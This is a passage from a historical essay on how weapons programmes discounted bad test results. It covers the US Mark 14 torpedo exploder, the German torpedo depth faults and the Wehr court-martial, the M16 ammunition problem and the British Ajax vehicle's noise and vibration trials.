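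But his command was a bad place to continue the trial. *Torpedoes* says that the Bureau had designed the exploder for northern latitudes and that it was poorly suited to the Southern Hemisphere. More failures there would have shown little about how an improved version might perform elsewhere, and his crews bore the risk, because a premature explosion warned the target and gave away the submarine's presence. The Council of American Ambassadors article, written by a former commander of the US submarine force, says that such explosions probably contributed to the loss of one or two American submarines.

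Christie, who wrote "We are licked" in his diary, gave in in December 1943 according to the Naval Submarine League history, or in March 1944 according to the Council of American Ambassadors.

### Why a perfect shot failed

After the Pacific Fleet disabled its magnetic triggers, premature explosions stopped, but more captains reported duds, torpedoes they heard strike a hull without exploding. Few people had expected trouble from the contact mechanism, which was much simpler than the magnetic trigger.

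In older exploders, the firing pin moved along the length of the torpedo, so a harder collision drove it forward with more force. In the Mark 6, a spring pushed the pins upwards on guide rods, at right angles to the torpedo's motion. When the torpedo hit a ship squarely and stopped, the block that carried the pins pressed hard against the rods, and friction held it back. The pins could move only if

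F > μma

where F is the force of the spring, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass of the block and a is the torpedo's deceleration.

The contact mechanism worked well in the Mark 13, an aircraft torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots. If the nose crumples by the same amount, deceleration increases with the square of the speed, so the Mark 14's was nearly double (46.3² / 33.5² = 1.91). The force could bend the guide rods, so that the firing pins moved too slowly or missed the explosive cap. The Smithsonian has a fired Mark 6 exploder with visibly bent guide rods.

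A torpedo that struck at an angle slowed down less violently, so its pins usually worked. This made field evidence unusually misleading, because captains tried to hit ships at right angles, where the exploder was most likely to fail, while a poorly aimed torpedo that struck a glancing blow was more likely to explode.

Newport found part of the problem in the late 1930s, when its staff tested the mechanism, found too much friction and fitted a stronger spring. This worked until torpedo speeds increased, but nobody then repeated the test. The Bureau recommended a stronger spring again before the end of 1942 but, according to *Torpedoes*, was too busy with other torpedo problems to see how serious the duds were.

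### Fifteen torpedoes at one tanker

On 24 July 1943 the *Tinosa*, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, intercepted the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Accounts differ on the opening salvos, but two torpedoes exploded near the stern and stopped the ship. According to the Submarine Force Museum, which quotes his patrol report, Daspit then fired one torpedo at a time and recorded hit after hit with no apparent effect. The eleventh struck the tanker, turned right and leapt out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote.

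He fired 15 torpedoes, and the last nine were duds. He saved the sixteenth and took it back to Pearl Harbor, where technicians examined it and found nothing wrong. Within a month, the *Haddock* damaged another tanker with two hits, then fired 11 more torpedoes at it, none of which exploded.

Daspit's attacks on the tanker were far better evidence than an ordinary patrol report. The tanker was not moving, so he could not have misjudged its speed, and he could see splashes against its side while his sound operator heard the torpedoes stop. Bad luck was also an implausible explanation for the repeated failures.

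### A cliff and a steel plate

Lockwood approved Commander Swede Momsen's suggestion to fire live torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. On 31 August the submarine *Muskallunge* fired three, according to the combined accounts of Matthews and NavSource. The first two exploded and the third did not. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead so that technicians could recover it and take it apart. They found that the exploder had released its firing pins, but not with enough force to set off the cap.

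The Pearl Harbor staff then devised a safer test. They filled warheads with cinder concrete instead of explosive, fitted them with working exploders and dropped them onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the staff tilted the plate so that the warheads struck it at a glancing angle, the exploders always worked.

*Torpedoes* gives the height of the drop as 900 feet, which is almost certainly a misprint for the 90 feet given in the Council of American Ambassadors article. Ignoring air resistance, the speed of a falling object is the square root of 2gh. An object dropped from 90 feet would land at about 76 feet per second, or 45 knots, almost exactly the speed of a Mark 14. From 900 feet it would land at about 143 knots. The staff would have learned little about torpedoes from an impact at that speed, and they would have needed an aircraft or a very high cliff to produce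 it.

Ten drops is a small sample, but the seven failures fit Daspit's experience. If 70% of square hits were duds, nine duds in a row would happen about once in 25 attempts (0.7⁹ = 0.04). That is unlikely but plausible, and *Torpedoes* is probably right that the *Tinosa*'s attack exaggerated the problem.

At the same time, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates hanging in Chesapeake Bay and also found that a direct impact caused too much friction. The formula above shows why there were two possible repairs. The Bureau preferred to increase F with a stronger spring, while the Pearl Harbor staff reduced m by making the moving parts lighter, which also put less strain on the guide rods. The *Barb* left Pearl Harbor on 30 September with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October the base had made enough parts for every submarine there. The Bureau adopted the lighter pin and added its stronger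 spring.

According to the Naval Submarine League history, the Bureau responded promptly once somebody had identified the fault. Matthews repeats the documentary's claim that the Bureau had already consulted Albert Einstein, who recognised that the pin was deforming and suggested an empty space in the nose to cushion the blow. If that is true, the Bureau did not follow a good lead, but a television documentary is weak evidence.

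### How each fault hid the next

The faults emerged one at a time because each hid the next. Correcting the torpedoes' running depth exposed the premature explosions, and disabling the magnetic trigger exposed the duds.

Because the torpedoes had several faults at once, each repair also looked disappointing. Suppose that deep running, premature explosions and duds each spoiled half of all well-aimed shots, independently of one another. Only one shot in eight would succeed, and correcting the depth would raise this to one in four. Three-quarters of well-aimed shots would still fail, so a captain could reasonably doubt that anyone had fixed anything. The real figures were different and the faults interacted, but the remaining faults still hid the benefit of each repair.

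Testing the parts separately keeps one fault from hiding another. The drop test needed no target ship or running torpedo, so neither a depth error nor a premature explosion could interfere with it. Newport could have done it in the 1930s with a few exploders and some concrete. It would not have revealed that the magnetic trigger behaved differently at different latitudes, because that required trials in different parts of the world.

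### Blandy's rebuke and the Bureau's defence

After more than a year and a half of war, Blandy sent Newport a severe letter. Much of the testing then under way, he wrote, "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even on a peacetime budget. He said it discredited both Newport and the Bureau that apparently nobody at either had questioned the design's adequacy without such tests. He made it permanent policy that the Navy would adopt no torpedo device as standard until it had been tested under conditions as close as possible to battle.

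Blandy had led the Bureau since before the war, so he was criticising his own organisation, and his admission about the budget is credible because he had every reason to blame a lack of money. His rule would probably have exposed the contact fault if the tests had included square hits at full speed. But it applied only before a device entered service, so it did not cover the handling of later complaints from the fleet, where most of the delay since 1941 had occurred. It also left the testing to the Bureau itself.

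*Torpedoes* partly defends the Bureau on the grounds that favourable figures misled it. In mid-1943 Lockwood's own command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots, along with over 600 hits. The official history admits that these figures were wrong but points out that the fleet had supplied them. Results also varied widely between captains using the same equipment in the same waters. Some reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%, which suggested that crews were to blame for many of the misses. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see what a torpedo had done.

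This is a fair defence against the charge that the Bureau knew the contact exploder was bad and hid it, but it is less convincing as a reason for failing to test. Only a torpedo that hits its target tests a contact exploder, so the nine failures should be measured against about 600 hits rather than all 1,800 shots. That raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, and even those hits included explosions caused by the magnetic trigger. Many duds must also have been reported as misses. The differences between captains showed that skill mattered, but they did not rule out a bad exploder as well.

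The Bureau also trusted the submariners inconsistently. It rejected their belief that 10% of torpedoes exploded early but was reassured by their count of nine duds, although both figures depended on what the same captains could see and hear from a submerged submarine.

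## What did the German navy's tests show before the war, and who kept it back?

In December 1936, German testers fired torpedoes through nets, the method that Newport's staff distrusted, and found that the torpedoes ran too deep. Newport did not measure any depth error in the Mark 14 until nearly five years later. The German navy approved a remedy in 1937, but further net shots in May 1939 showed that it had failed. The officer in charge of the tests did not tell his superiors, and Germany went to war that September with the fault uncorrected.

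### Three bodies and one test owner

The Torpedo Inspectorate (TI) was responsible for developing the navy's torpedoes and keeping them fit for use. Vice Admiral Friedrich Götting headed it from 1934 to December 1939. The TI oversaw the Torpedo Experimental Institute (TVA) at Eckernförde, which developed and tested torpedoes and arranged their manufacture. Oskar Wehr, later a rear admiral, ran the TVA from September 1935 to November 1939. *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010), a thesis based partly on the records of Wehr's court-martial, notes that these bodies had a complete monopoly, with no competition from private firms.

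In 1937 the navy set up a separate trials command, the TEK, to test the TVA's new products and the torpedo equipment of ships. The TVA's leaders, who had previously controlled all testing, resented the new command and took it as a sign that the naval high command did not trust them to judge their own work. According to Captain Junker, Götting's chief of staff, the TVA almost always rejected the TEK's criticism without considering it.

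The TVA formally answered to the TI, but the TI had too few engineers to supervise it and relied on the TVA for information. Under rules issued in December 1937, the results of firing exercises went first to the TVA, then to the torpedo school and the TEK, and last to the TI. The TVA therefore owned the tests, and it also decided what to test for. Krauß's dissertation on weapons testing in the German navy, *Rüstung und Rüstungserprobung in der deutschen Marinegeschichte unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Torpedoversuchsanstalt* (2006), quotes Wehr as saying in 1964 that the TVA had set its own military requirements.

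### What the nets showed

In December 1936 the TVA set the G7a, which ran on compressed air, to a depth of 4 metres, but the nets showed it running at 6.5 metres. In June 1937 the TVA fired 68 more shots, and torpedoes ran 1.8 metres too deep at short range and 1 metre too deep at extreme range.

Wright also gives a depth error of 2.75 metres in 1936 for the G7e, an electric torpedo that left no trail of bubbles, but this figure is doubtful. Krauß reproduces a wartime list in which Professor Cornelius, who had led torpedo development at the TVA until the mid-1930s, set out prewar omissions. According to Cornelius, the navy checked the G7e's depth in peacetime with only 14 shots from two prototypes, all of them within tolerance. A retest in April 1940 found an error of up to 2.7 metres, so Wright's figure may come from that test.

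The proposed remedy was a new spring for the depth control. In July 1937 a trial of 49 shots suggested that it worked, but the testers had used experimental torpedoes instead of the standard models. Mohr, the naval engineer in charge of the trial, wanted more tests. Wehr overruled him and proposed to a meeting of TI officials that the whole fleet should get the spring immediately. They agreed and made it a top priority, but through an oversight the official orders said "when possible". The first torpedoes with the new spring were not available until January 1939, so Mohr could have run another year of tests without delaying them.

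TI officials approved the spring in 1937 and must have known what it was for, so Wright can't be quite right that the TI had no idea of any depth problem until reports arrived from the front. But they didn't know that the spring had failed.

Meanwhile, German U-boats had gone to help the Nationalists in the Spanish Civil War, and reports came back of torpedoes that failed to run straight or at a predictable depth. The navy tested torpedoes from ships that had served there. After two unsatisfactory series, the high command ordered the TEK to run a third under the most stringent conditions possible. In February 1938 it tested 27 torpedoes, and 74% of the shots failed. Wright's percentages correspond to 13 engine failures, two steering failures and five depth-gear failures. The tests probably understated the depth problem, because the TEK used no nets and its depth recorder did not work properly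 at the torpedoes' top speed.

Two conferences that year discussed the engines, speed and steering, but not depth. Later, most of the problems they discussed improved considerably. The trials were therefore useful, despite Wehr's objections, but only for the faults they measured well.

In October 1938 the captain of the destroyer *Richard Beitzen* reported depth variations of up to four metres, "enough to shake one's faith in the weapon". The TVA received a copy and did not pass it on to the TI. The Fleet Command also complained about depth-keeping that year, but added that the TVA had guaranteed to fix the problem in all new torpedoes. While everyone was waiting for the new spring, it was easy to treat a bad result as a known fault that would soon be fixed.

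That excuse no longer held after the net shots of May 1939, which showed significant errors in torpedoes with the new spring. Wehr was then on leave after a nervous breakdown. According to Krauß, Wehr's deputy, Frerichs, clearly ordered that the fault be put right at once, but the engineer responsible did not carry out the order. Frerichs left a memo for Wehr instead of reporting to the TI. Wehr found it when he returned on 20 June and did not report the results either. At the beginning of September the TVA fired 215 more net shots with the G7a. The results were again unsatisfactory, and Wehr again withheld them.

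The TI might have heard about the fault from the fleet if it had kept asking for reports. A special order of October 1938 required ships to report every torpedo failure in detail, but it expired on 1 April 1939, about three months after the first torpedoes with the new spring became available. The TEK withdrew a similar questionnaire in July because it thought it had enough data.

### Two shots at a plate

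The navy had much less evidence about its pistols. In 1928 it approved the contact pistol after two shots at a hanging plate. Both torpedoes glanced off a beam attached to the plate instead of hitting the plate itself, and nobody accurately measured the angle. Both pistols still went off, and the navy counted the test as a success. A pistol that failed half the time would pass such a test one time in four.

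The pistol was supposed to work whenever a torpedo struck a hull at 21 degrees or more, where 90 degrees is a square hit. Two further plate shots in autumn 1938 showed that it did so only if the torpedo had rolled by no more than five degrees. With ten degrees of roll, it needed an angle of more than 50 degrees. The pistol was therefore unreliable on glancing hits, unlike the American contact exploder, which was unreliable on square hits. The navy approved some small changes, including a steel tip on the pistol's nose, but did not test them.

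The TVA checked each magnetic pistol by firing it through a strong magnetic field in an obsolete torpedo, the G7v. This showed that the pistol reacted, but not that it would react at the right moment under a ship. In the G7a and G7e, vibration during the run could set the pistol off early, a fault that did not appear in the G7v.

Paul Schreiber, who was responsible for the pistols, was also accused of recording only the last, successful shot for each one. After the war a Dr Bartram defended him, saying these were production checks to confirm that each pistol was in order before it left the TVA. That is a reasonable way to certify a pistol, but it discarded the record of failed shots, which might have revealed a pattern.

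Before the war the navy fired only two magnetic torpedoes with live warheads at ships, the old *Niobe* and *Weserland*. Both worked, but Wehr said the main purpose was to demonstrate the effect of an explosion under a ship. Schreiber testified that he had repeatedly asked for live shots in the open sea. Wright reports that the high command turned down requests from the TI and the TVA for trials in rough water, saying it had no ships available.

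### Wehr's reasons

Wehr explained himself at length to the court-martial. He was trying to stay out of prison, so his account calls for some caution, but Wright thinks he sincerely believed it was his duty to protect confidence in the torpedo. Throughout his time at the TVA, Wehr had criticised anything that might undermine that confidence.

He complained that the TEK had tested the torpedoes from Spain under "impossible conditions" that ruined them. The complaint was fair, because testers can make almost any machine fail if they treat it badly enough, but it did not apply to the net shots, which the TVA had carried out on its own range.

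Wehr also argued that bad news would harm morale at the front and was useless without a solution, but in June 1939 the war had not begun. Once it did, crews were bound to discover the fault, and it was better for them to learn of it before a battle than during one. Withholding problems until he could solve them also kept the hardest ones secret the longest. The TI and the high command could have helped by giving him more staff or telling him to drop other projects. Cornelius told the court that once the TVA concentrated on depth-keeping, it found a solution in about six months.

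Wehr's most important reason was that he thought depth hardly mattered with a magnetic pistol. A torpedo that ran two metres too deep would still work, and one that ran too shallow would hit the hull and set off the contact pistol. Many officers agreed, but his predecessor, Admiral Faber, pointed out that the magnetic pistol was useless outside certain magnetic zones and that an enemy might learn to reduce the magnetism of its ships. The court found that the TVA had known for about a year before the war that such protection was practically possible. As with the Mark 14, running too deep could also keep even a sound magnetic pistol from responding. The pistol was untested, yet Wehr used it as a reason to ignore a measured fault in depth-keeping.

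By the time he left, the TVA had made more than 90 modifications to the G7a without reporting any of them to the TI. He also said that a special report on every problem would have been absurd, that the rules did not require it, and that the TI would have heard anything important by telephone or from liaison officers. His workload was certainly heavy, and about half the TVA's posts were still vacant during the court-martial. But a depth fault in the navy's standard torpedo was more than a minor detail, and Faber testified that in his day even the smallest modification had needed approval from above.

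Wehr's final defence was that a report would have changed nothing, because the TVA's priority was to develop new torpedoes and it regarded the G7a and G7e as "dead stock". He may be right that the TI would have ignored a report. But his silence from 20 June to mid-October lost almost four months, and the TVA's solution arrived in May 1940, a month after the U-boats needed it off Norway. If the TI had acted promptly in June 1939, the same work might have been finished by January 1940.

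### From the first failures to Norway

The torpedoes began to fail as soon as the war started. In September 1939 *U-39* fired three with magnetic pistols at the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. According to Nedelchev, in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis*, all three exploded early and gave away the U-boat's position, and British destroyers sank it. Much as Newport did, the TVA first responded to such complaints by suggesting that captains were blaming the torpedoes for their own bad shooting. Captains did exaggerate, but they were also well trained. In peacetime each boat had to complete 132 simulated attacks before it could fire a real torpedo.

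Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, soon ordered them to stop using the magnetic pistol. Captains would now have to rely on contact pistols, which made the depth fault vital. When the heads of the TI, TVA and TEK met on 8 October to discuss the order, Wehr did not mention the fault. Neither did anyone else, although several of them knew about it. Frerichs thought they were too shocked by the failure of the magnetic pistol to raise it. That might excuse Wehr's silence in the meeting, but he still did not report the fault when Junker asked him, on the way to his car, whether the depth-keeping was in order.

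Two of Wehr's subordinates then persuaded him to write to Götting, and six days after the meeting he recommended a fixed depth setting of 3.5 metres, without explaining that the torpedoes ran too deep. Götting later accused him of being deliberately vague. Wehr replied that he had wanted to tell captains how to get round the problem and that the TI could have asked for details. Götting could have asked, but Wehr had given him little reason to. By the end of October Dönitz was allowing for an error of up to two metres, and he wrote in his war diary that at least 30% of all torpedoes were failing.

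About 30 U-boats supported Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940, and by then they were using magnetic pistols again. On 11 April three boats fired 12 magnetic torpedoes, and between six and eight of them exploded on their own. Dönitz switched to contact firing. On 15 April Günther Prien, captain of *U-47*, fired eight contact torpedoes at anchored British transports and hit nothing. The head of the TI then told Dönitz that new tests showed the G7e running up to 2.7 metres too deep.

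Captains could correct only part of this error by setting torpedoes to run shallower. A torpedo set to less than about three metres was liable to break the surface, and one set to three metres might run at 5.7 metres, deep enough to pass under a destroyer. Dönitz concluded that contact firing was useless against any ship with a draught of less than five or six metres, and that the magnetic pistol was unreliable near the fjords. Prien told him that he could hardly be expected to fight with a dummy rifle.

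Dönitz believed that working torpedoes would have sunk a battleship, five cruisers, six destroyers and three large transports. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's commander-in-chief, later had a correction entered in Dönitz's war diary. According to it, torpedo failures had not been unusually common off Norway compared with earlier months of the war, and ordinary misses were the largest cause of unsuccessful shots there, at 41.8%. The U-boats had faced small, fast, well-guarded targets and short, light nights. But Raeder acknowledged that torpedoes had failed at two to three times the acceptable rate in the first eight months of the war. Some of the supposed misses may have been depth failures.

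### Who was convicted?

On 20 April 1940 Raeder set up a commission to investigate. Its inspectors arrived without warning so that nobody could alter the records. Krauß objects that the commission's members came from the organisations whose failures it was investigating, which made an objective result unlikely.

The case went to the Reich Court-Martial, Germany's highest military court, which gave its verdict on 11 December 1941 after a main hearing of six weeks:

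| Defendant | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Oskar Wehr | Head of the TVA | 2 years 6 months in prison |
| Max Rothemund | Department head at the TVA, responsible for torpedo development | 1 year 6 months in prison |
| Paul Schreiber | Department head at the TVA, responsible for pistols | 9 months in prison |
| Friedrich Götting | Head of the TI | Acquitted |

Hitler changed the prison terms to fortress detention of the same length, which was a milder punishment. Rothemund was free after seven months and went to work on aircraft torpedoes.

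Accounts of the trial vary. Nedelchev says only that TVA staff went to prison. Wright names the same three men as Krauß but also mentions charges against Captain Scherf, the head of the TEK. Krauß's account is better because it sets out the indictment and the judgment. He lists four defendants, and Scherf is not among them. He also cites a legal study by Ludwig Hannemann, who concluded that the trial was fair and that Nazi ideology had not shaped the verdicts.

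The court convicted all three men of negligence, not of a deliberate cover-up. It found that Wehr had underrated the importance of depth, trusted the magnetic pistol too much, paid too little attention to doubts about the contact pistol in July 1939 and failed to report the depth fault in time. Junker gave some of the most damaging testimony about Wehr's silence, but Junker's own chief was on trial and stood to gain if the blame fell on the TVA.

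Wright holds the high command mainly responsible for the faulty pistols, because it gave the final clearance for the torpedo, it alone could order more tests of a pistol already in service, and it refused the trials at sea that might have exposed the faults. He blames Wehr for the depth fault, but only from 20 June 1939, because until then Wehr had reason to believe that the new spring worked. This is a little generous, since Wehr believed it partly because he had overruled the engineer who wanted to check.

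Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Glorious sinking…*, an article on a military history blog, makes a stronger charge against the high command. It says Götting twice urgently warned Raeder's staff about defective torpedoes before the war and they ignored him. This is hard to reconcile with Wright's evidence that Wehr kept the TI uninformed. The warnings may have been the requests for sea trials, but that is a guess. A blog is also weak support for such a serious claim.

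Raeder, who headed the high command, had started the proceedings, and nobody from the high command stood trial. The court also traced the inadequate depth tests back to Cornelius and to Captain Hirth, who had run the TVA before Faber. Raeder excused them both because they had left by 1935, before anyone had the experience that made the later mistakes inexcusable. In November 1939, Raeder had put Cornelius in charge of repairing the torpedoes.

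### What punishment did not fix

Most of the repairs came before the verdict. In December 1939 Raeder replaced Götting with Rear Admiral Kummetz, whom Dönitz praised for looking into the crews' complaints with an open mind. Cornelius brought in scientists and private firms. By June 1940 he could report that net shots had confirmed the depth-keeping of the latest G7e torpedoes and that an improved contact pistol had worked in ten shots out of ten at 30 degrees. The G7a still ran about a metre too deep on average. According to figures the navy's torpedo office compiled for the Allies, clear torpedo failures fell from 17% of single shots in 1940 to 11% in 1941 and 6% in 1943. The sentences came in December 1941, too late to explain that year's drop.

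The trial may have encouraged other officers to report faults, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Raeder's circular about the verdict, dated 9 February 1942, said that the navy had punished those responsible, but it also complained of exaggerated criticism and told senior officers to keep knowledge of such faults inside the navy. Dönitz argued after the war that the same body should never develop a weapon, test it and decide whether it was fit for service.

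On 30 January 1942, seven weeks after the verdict, the crew of *U-94* examined their torpedoes in mid-Atlantic and found the last serious depth fault. The depth control sat in a chamber that was supposed to stay at normal atmospheric pressure. A submerged U-boat often released compressed air inside its hull, which raised the pressure, and some of this air leaked into the chamber. The extra pressure pushed in the same direction as the depth spring, so the torpedo had to go deeper before the water pressure could balance the two. An excess of a fifth of an atmosphere would add about two metres to its depth. When the navy checked the submarines in port, it found the same problem in half of their torpedoes.

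U-boats off Norway had sometimes stayed under water for 20 hours a day, so this leak probably caused some of the deep running there. Nobody had evidence of the leak, so Wehr had not withheld any. The TVA's net shots could have revealed the leak only if the torpedoes had first spent hours in a submerged boat. In May 1940 Dönitz had called it criminal to approve the contact pistol after two shots, but after *U-94*'s discovery he wrote in his diary that even complicated trials could hardly reproduce the conditions at sea.

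## Do modern weapons programmes still discount bad test results?

Officials have discounted bad test results in at least two programmes since those at Newport and Eckernförde, although armed forces now have better instruments and more people whose job is to question a design. The US Army sent soldiers to Vietnam with M16 rifles and a type of ammunition that made the rifles jam more often. The British Army kept crews in its Ajax armoured vehicle after government scientists and its own trials unit warned about noise and vibration. Five years later, it declared the vehicle ready too early.

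### The M16's powder

The M16 is a light automatic rifle that uses some of the gas from each shot to work its mechanism, which its designers had matched to a powder made by DuPont. In 1964 the Army switched to another type, ball powder, because ammunition makers struggled to reach the specified bullet speed with DuPont's powder without exceeding the pressure limit. But ball powder drove the mechanism faster and left more residue. In tests, rifles firing it often exceeded their specified maximum of 850 rounds a minute and malfunctioned several times as often as with the original powder.

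Colt, the manufacturer, told the Army that its rifles could not reliably meet the limit with ball powder. The Army let Colt use the original powder in acceptance tests, which rifles had to pass before delivery, but kept sending ball-powder ammunition to Vietnam. The officials who allowed this knew that the powder affected the result. Newport had also tested its weapon in a different condition from the one the fleet used, but its staff did not realise how much the difference mattered.

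When soldiers reported jams, Army investigators blamed poor cleaning, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had blamed torpedo crews. The investigators were partly right, because dirt and corrosion made spent cartridge cases stick. But the Army had issued too few cleaning kits, and many soldiers believed the rifle hardly needed cleaning. The mechanism also ran too fast, which cleaning could not fix. The Army later fitted a new buffer that slowed the mechanism and chrome-plated the chamber against corrosion.

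A congressional subcommittee under Richard Ichord reported in October 1967 that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". Thomas McNaugher's history, *The M16 Controversies* (1984), puts more weight on how the Army and the Defense Department ran the programme. The two views are compatible. Officials needed rifles for a growing war, and enforcing the limit would have delayed deliveries. That is enough to explain the exception without assuming anyone wanted soldiers to have a bad rifle, but it doesn't excuse leaving the ammunition uncorrected once the jams began.

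### Building Ajax before the tests were over

Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles, including a scout vehicle with a 40 mm cannon and a personnel carrier called Ares. The British Army ordered it to replace vehicles that were more than 40 years old. General Dynamics UK won the design contract in 2010 and the contract to build 589 vehicles in 2014, before it had finished demonstrating the design. According to the Ministry of Defence's *HS&EP Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), led by the ministry's director of health and safety, this overlap secured £600 million in savings and a further £125 million discount. Demonstration then fell behind while manufacture kept to its timetable, so a bad test result would affect vehicles already on the production line.

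The contract gave General Dynamics little reason to delay production until technical problems were solved. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP quoted the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, as finding that the contract rewarded production milestones and that the company kept building vehicles while problems remained. The Army would also have found it hard to abandon Ajax. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) describes how successive defence reviews gave Ajax more roles and left the Army more dependent on it.

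### A calculator in place of a measurement

British law limits a worker's daily exposure to noise, measured at the ear, to an average of 87 decibels over eight hours. Maximum levels in Ajax were around 117. Decibels are logarithmic, so 30 more means a thousand times as much sound energy. At 117 decibels, an unprotected ear would reach the daily limit in about 29 seconds (8 hours divided by 1,000). The crews' hearing therefore depended on how long they spent in the vehicle and on their headsets, which gave no protection against vibration.

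In December 2018, after soldiers suffered motion sickness in the company's trials, the ministry's procurement body, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), issued a safety notice about vibration. DE&S told crews to work out their maximum safe time with a General Dynamics calculator that took account of speed and terrain. For the longer term, it called for a "design upgrade to reduce vibration". It renewed the notice in April 2019. The ministry's reviewers found no evidence that anyone installed an engineering remedy while soldiers were at risk.

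The calculator relied on a small set of data, mostly from General Dynamics, and left out some sources of noise and vibration. Like Newport's depth recorder, it was not an independent reference. Unlike Newport's staff, however, DE&S had a warning from experts. In January 2020 the ministry's own scientists, at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), said the calculator might underestimate the true noise and vibration levels.

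By then soldiers also had direct evidence of excessive vibration. In October 2019 the Army's Armoured Trials and Development Unit began rehearsing for its trials of Ares, and Army crews spent long periods in the vehicle for the first time. Vibration exceeded the limit on each of the first three days. The unit asked for monitoring equipment in every vehicle, and in December General Dynamics accepted that vibration needed to be measured. The reviewers saw no evidence that the company ever fitted the equipment.

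In one message that December, the trials unit warned against "a Chernobyl style approach of known hazard exposure and then medical checks". In February 2020 the unit's commanding officer advised against starting the trials. He called it unethical to rely on the company's unverified data and calculator, and said he had no confidence in its record of providing safety information.

He later agreed to go ahead on condition that crews could stop if they felt symptoms of vibration. His consent is the best defence of the officials who let the trials begin on 9 March. But the arrangement relied on soldiers noticing symptoms, so they might already have been harmed by the time they stopped. DE&S's advice to the Army had also failed to convey how strong the scientists' warnings were.

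### The report that lasted a few days

In March 2020 members of an Army safety team took their concerns outside the chain of command to the military's own regulator, the Defence Safety Authority. Its staff turned the members' emails and documents into a report entitled "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX". The Ministry of Defence review dates the report to 4 May, while Sheldon (2023), in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, gives 6 May. The Authority withdrew it on 7 May, according to both, and never reissued it.

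The Authority was worried about the quality of the evidence and the lack of consultation. Those were fair criticisms of a report that its staff had compiled from other people's documents, but they were also a reason to measure the noise and vibration. People discussed the concerns at meetings in May and June, but the trials resumed on 22 June, after a pause for the pandemic, with no instruments in the vehicles. In July five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and in August three went with possible hearing loss.

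In August, DE&S finally asked the Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine to take independent measurements. The institute's first findings, on 10 September, were inconclusive but pointed to a problem. It suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but nobody did so. On 18 September, Dstl reported an error in the calculator, which meant crews had experienced much more noise than anyone had thought. Three days later another unit, the Household Cavalry Regiment, began training on the vehicle.

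The Army did postpone a further series of trials that month. On 9 November, after tests found the same noise in a production vehicle, the programme's head banned driving. In its full report in December, the naval institute found that a crew member might, in the worst case, exceed the legal limit for whole-body vibration in about an hour. Trials restarted in early 2021, and the ministry stopped all use of the vehicle in June after more soldiers reported symptoms.

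### Seventy-five events and twelve reports

The injuries were hard for senior staff to detect. Between June 2020 and June 2021 the trials unit listed 75 events involving symptoms or possible injury in its own spreadsheet. The Army's central incident office had received only 12 reports by November 2020, because the unit sent them in batches and did not complete the proper forms. The programme's safety panel, which met regularly before the first trials, recorded twisted ankles and trapped fingers in its minutes, but no possible injuries from noise or vibration.

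General Dynamics' crews firmly said they had not experienced such problems, and they may have been telling the truth. The Army crews drove for long periods and had switched from the company's Bluetooth headsets to a standard military one that did not count as protective equipment. The different headset could explain a difference in noise, but not in vibration. The Ministry of Defence reviewers accepted that officials had faced conflicting evidence, but concluded that the accumulated warnings justified stopping. DE&S and the Army had instead kept asking for more data.

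Asking for more data is often sensible, but here soldiers stayed in the vehicles while it was collected. By December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, 17 were under specialist care, and 40 had declined an assessment or not yet attended one. Eleven, seven of whom had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax, needed long-term restrictions on their exposure to noise. Four had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The reviewers thought Ajax might have contributed to hearing loss but could not establish that it had.

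### Errors of judgement

Clive Sheldon, a barrister whom the defence secretary asked to investigate, found no misconduct, but he did find errors of judgement, and optimism among senior people. The schedule is the most telling example. The Army had to reach "initial operating capability", the point at which it could send a first group of vehicles on operations, by July 2020, and treated the date as "immovable". When the programme fell behind, officials kept the date but required fewer, less capable vehicles. The programme director put the chance of meeting this easier target at 30% in July 2019 and at 10% by September. Reports to the ministry's head office described the target as challenging but achievable.

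Sheldon thinks that pressure to stay on schedule led to compromises on safety and influenced decisions to continue trials. He also reports that DE&S discouraged Dstl from taking its technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team. Staff saw passing a problem upwards as a sign of failure, and were reluctant to report noise and vibration until they understood the problem. Oskar Wehr had a similar rule of withholding a torpedo fault until he had a solution, but he was one man with a definite test result, whereas the Ajax warnings were spread across several offices.

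The ministry's own reviewers wrote that the Army did not believe it was harming people, because it tacitly expected soldiers to put up with noise and vibration, a motive Sheldon's summary does not emphasise. Losing expertise made that belief easier to hold. The Army had disbanded its working group on noise and vibration in 2018, the year of the first safety notice. RUSI (2022), a defence think tank, argues that a government that runs down its own expertise has to rely on what companies claim is possible.

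Neither review gives a full account of the manufacturer's side. Sheldon's remit excluded the company's culture and performance. The ministry's reviewers wrote that General Dynamics had built a vehicle the ministry considered unfit for purpose, but the ministry was in dispute with the company at the time. General Dynamics could point out that the government supplied the military headset, although the contract made the company responsible for integrating it with the vehicle. RUSI blames the ministry, the Army, the procurement body and industry, which fits the evidence better than blaming any one of them.

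### Declared ready

After the 2021 halt, a defence minister promised that initial operating capability would not be declared until the ministry had settled on long-term solutions to the noise and vibration, according to UK Defence Journal, which quotes the pledge. In January 2023 the ministry's top official told MPs that it had found a workable solution and that the vehicle had passed user trials. Officials in 2025 therefore had some reason to think the problem was over.

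According to a ministerial answer that an MP read out in the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the programme met all its criteria on 23 July 2025 and the Army declared the capability on 15 September. The government declared it on 5 November, though some accounts give 6 November, which may be when the public heard.

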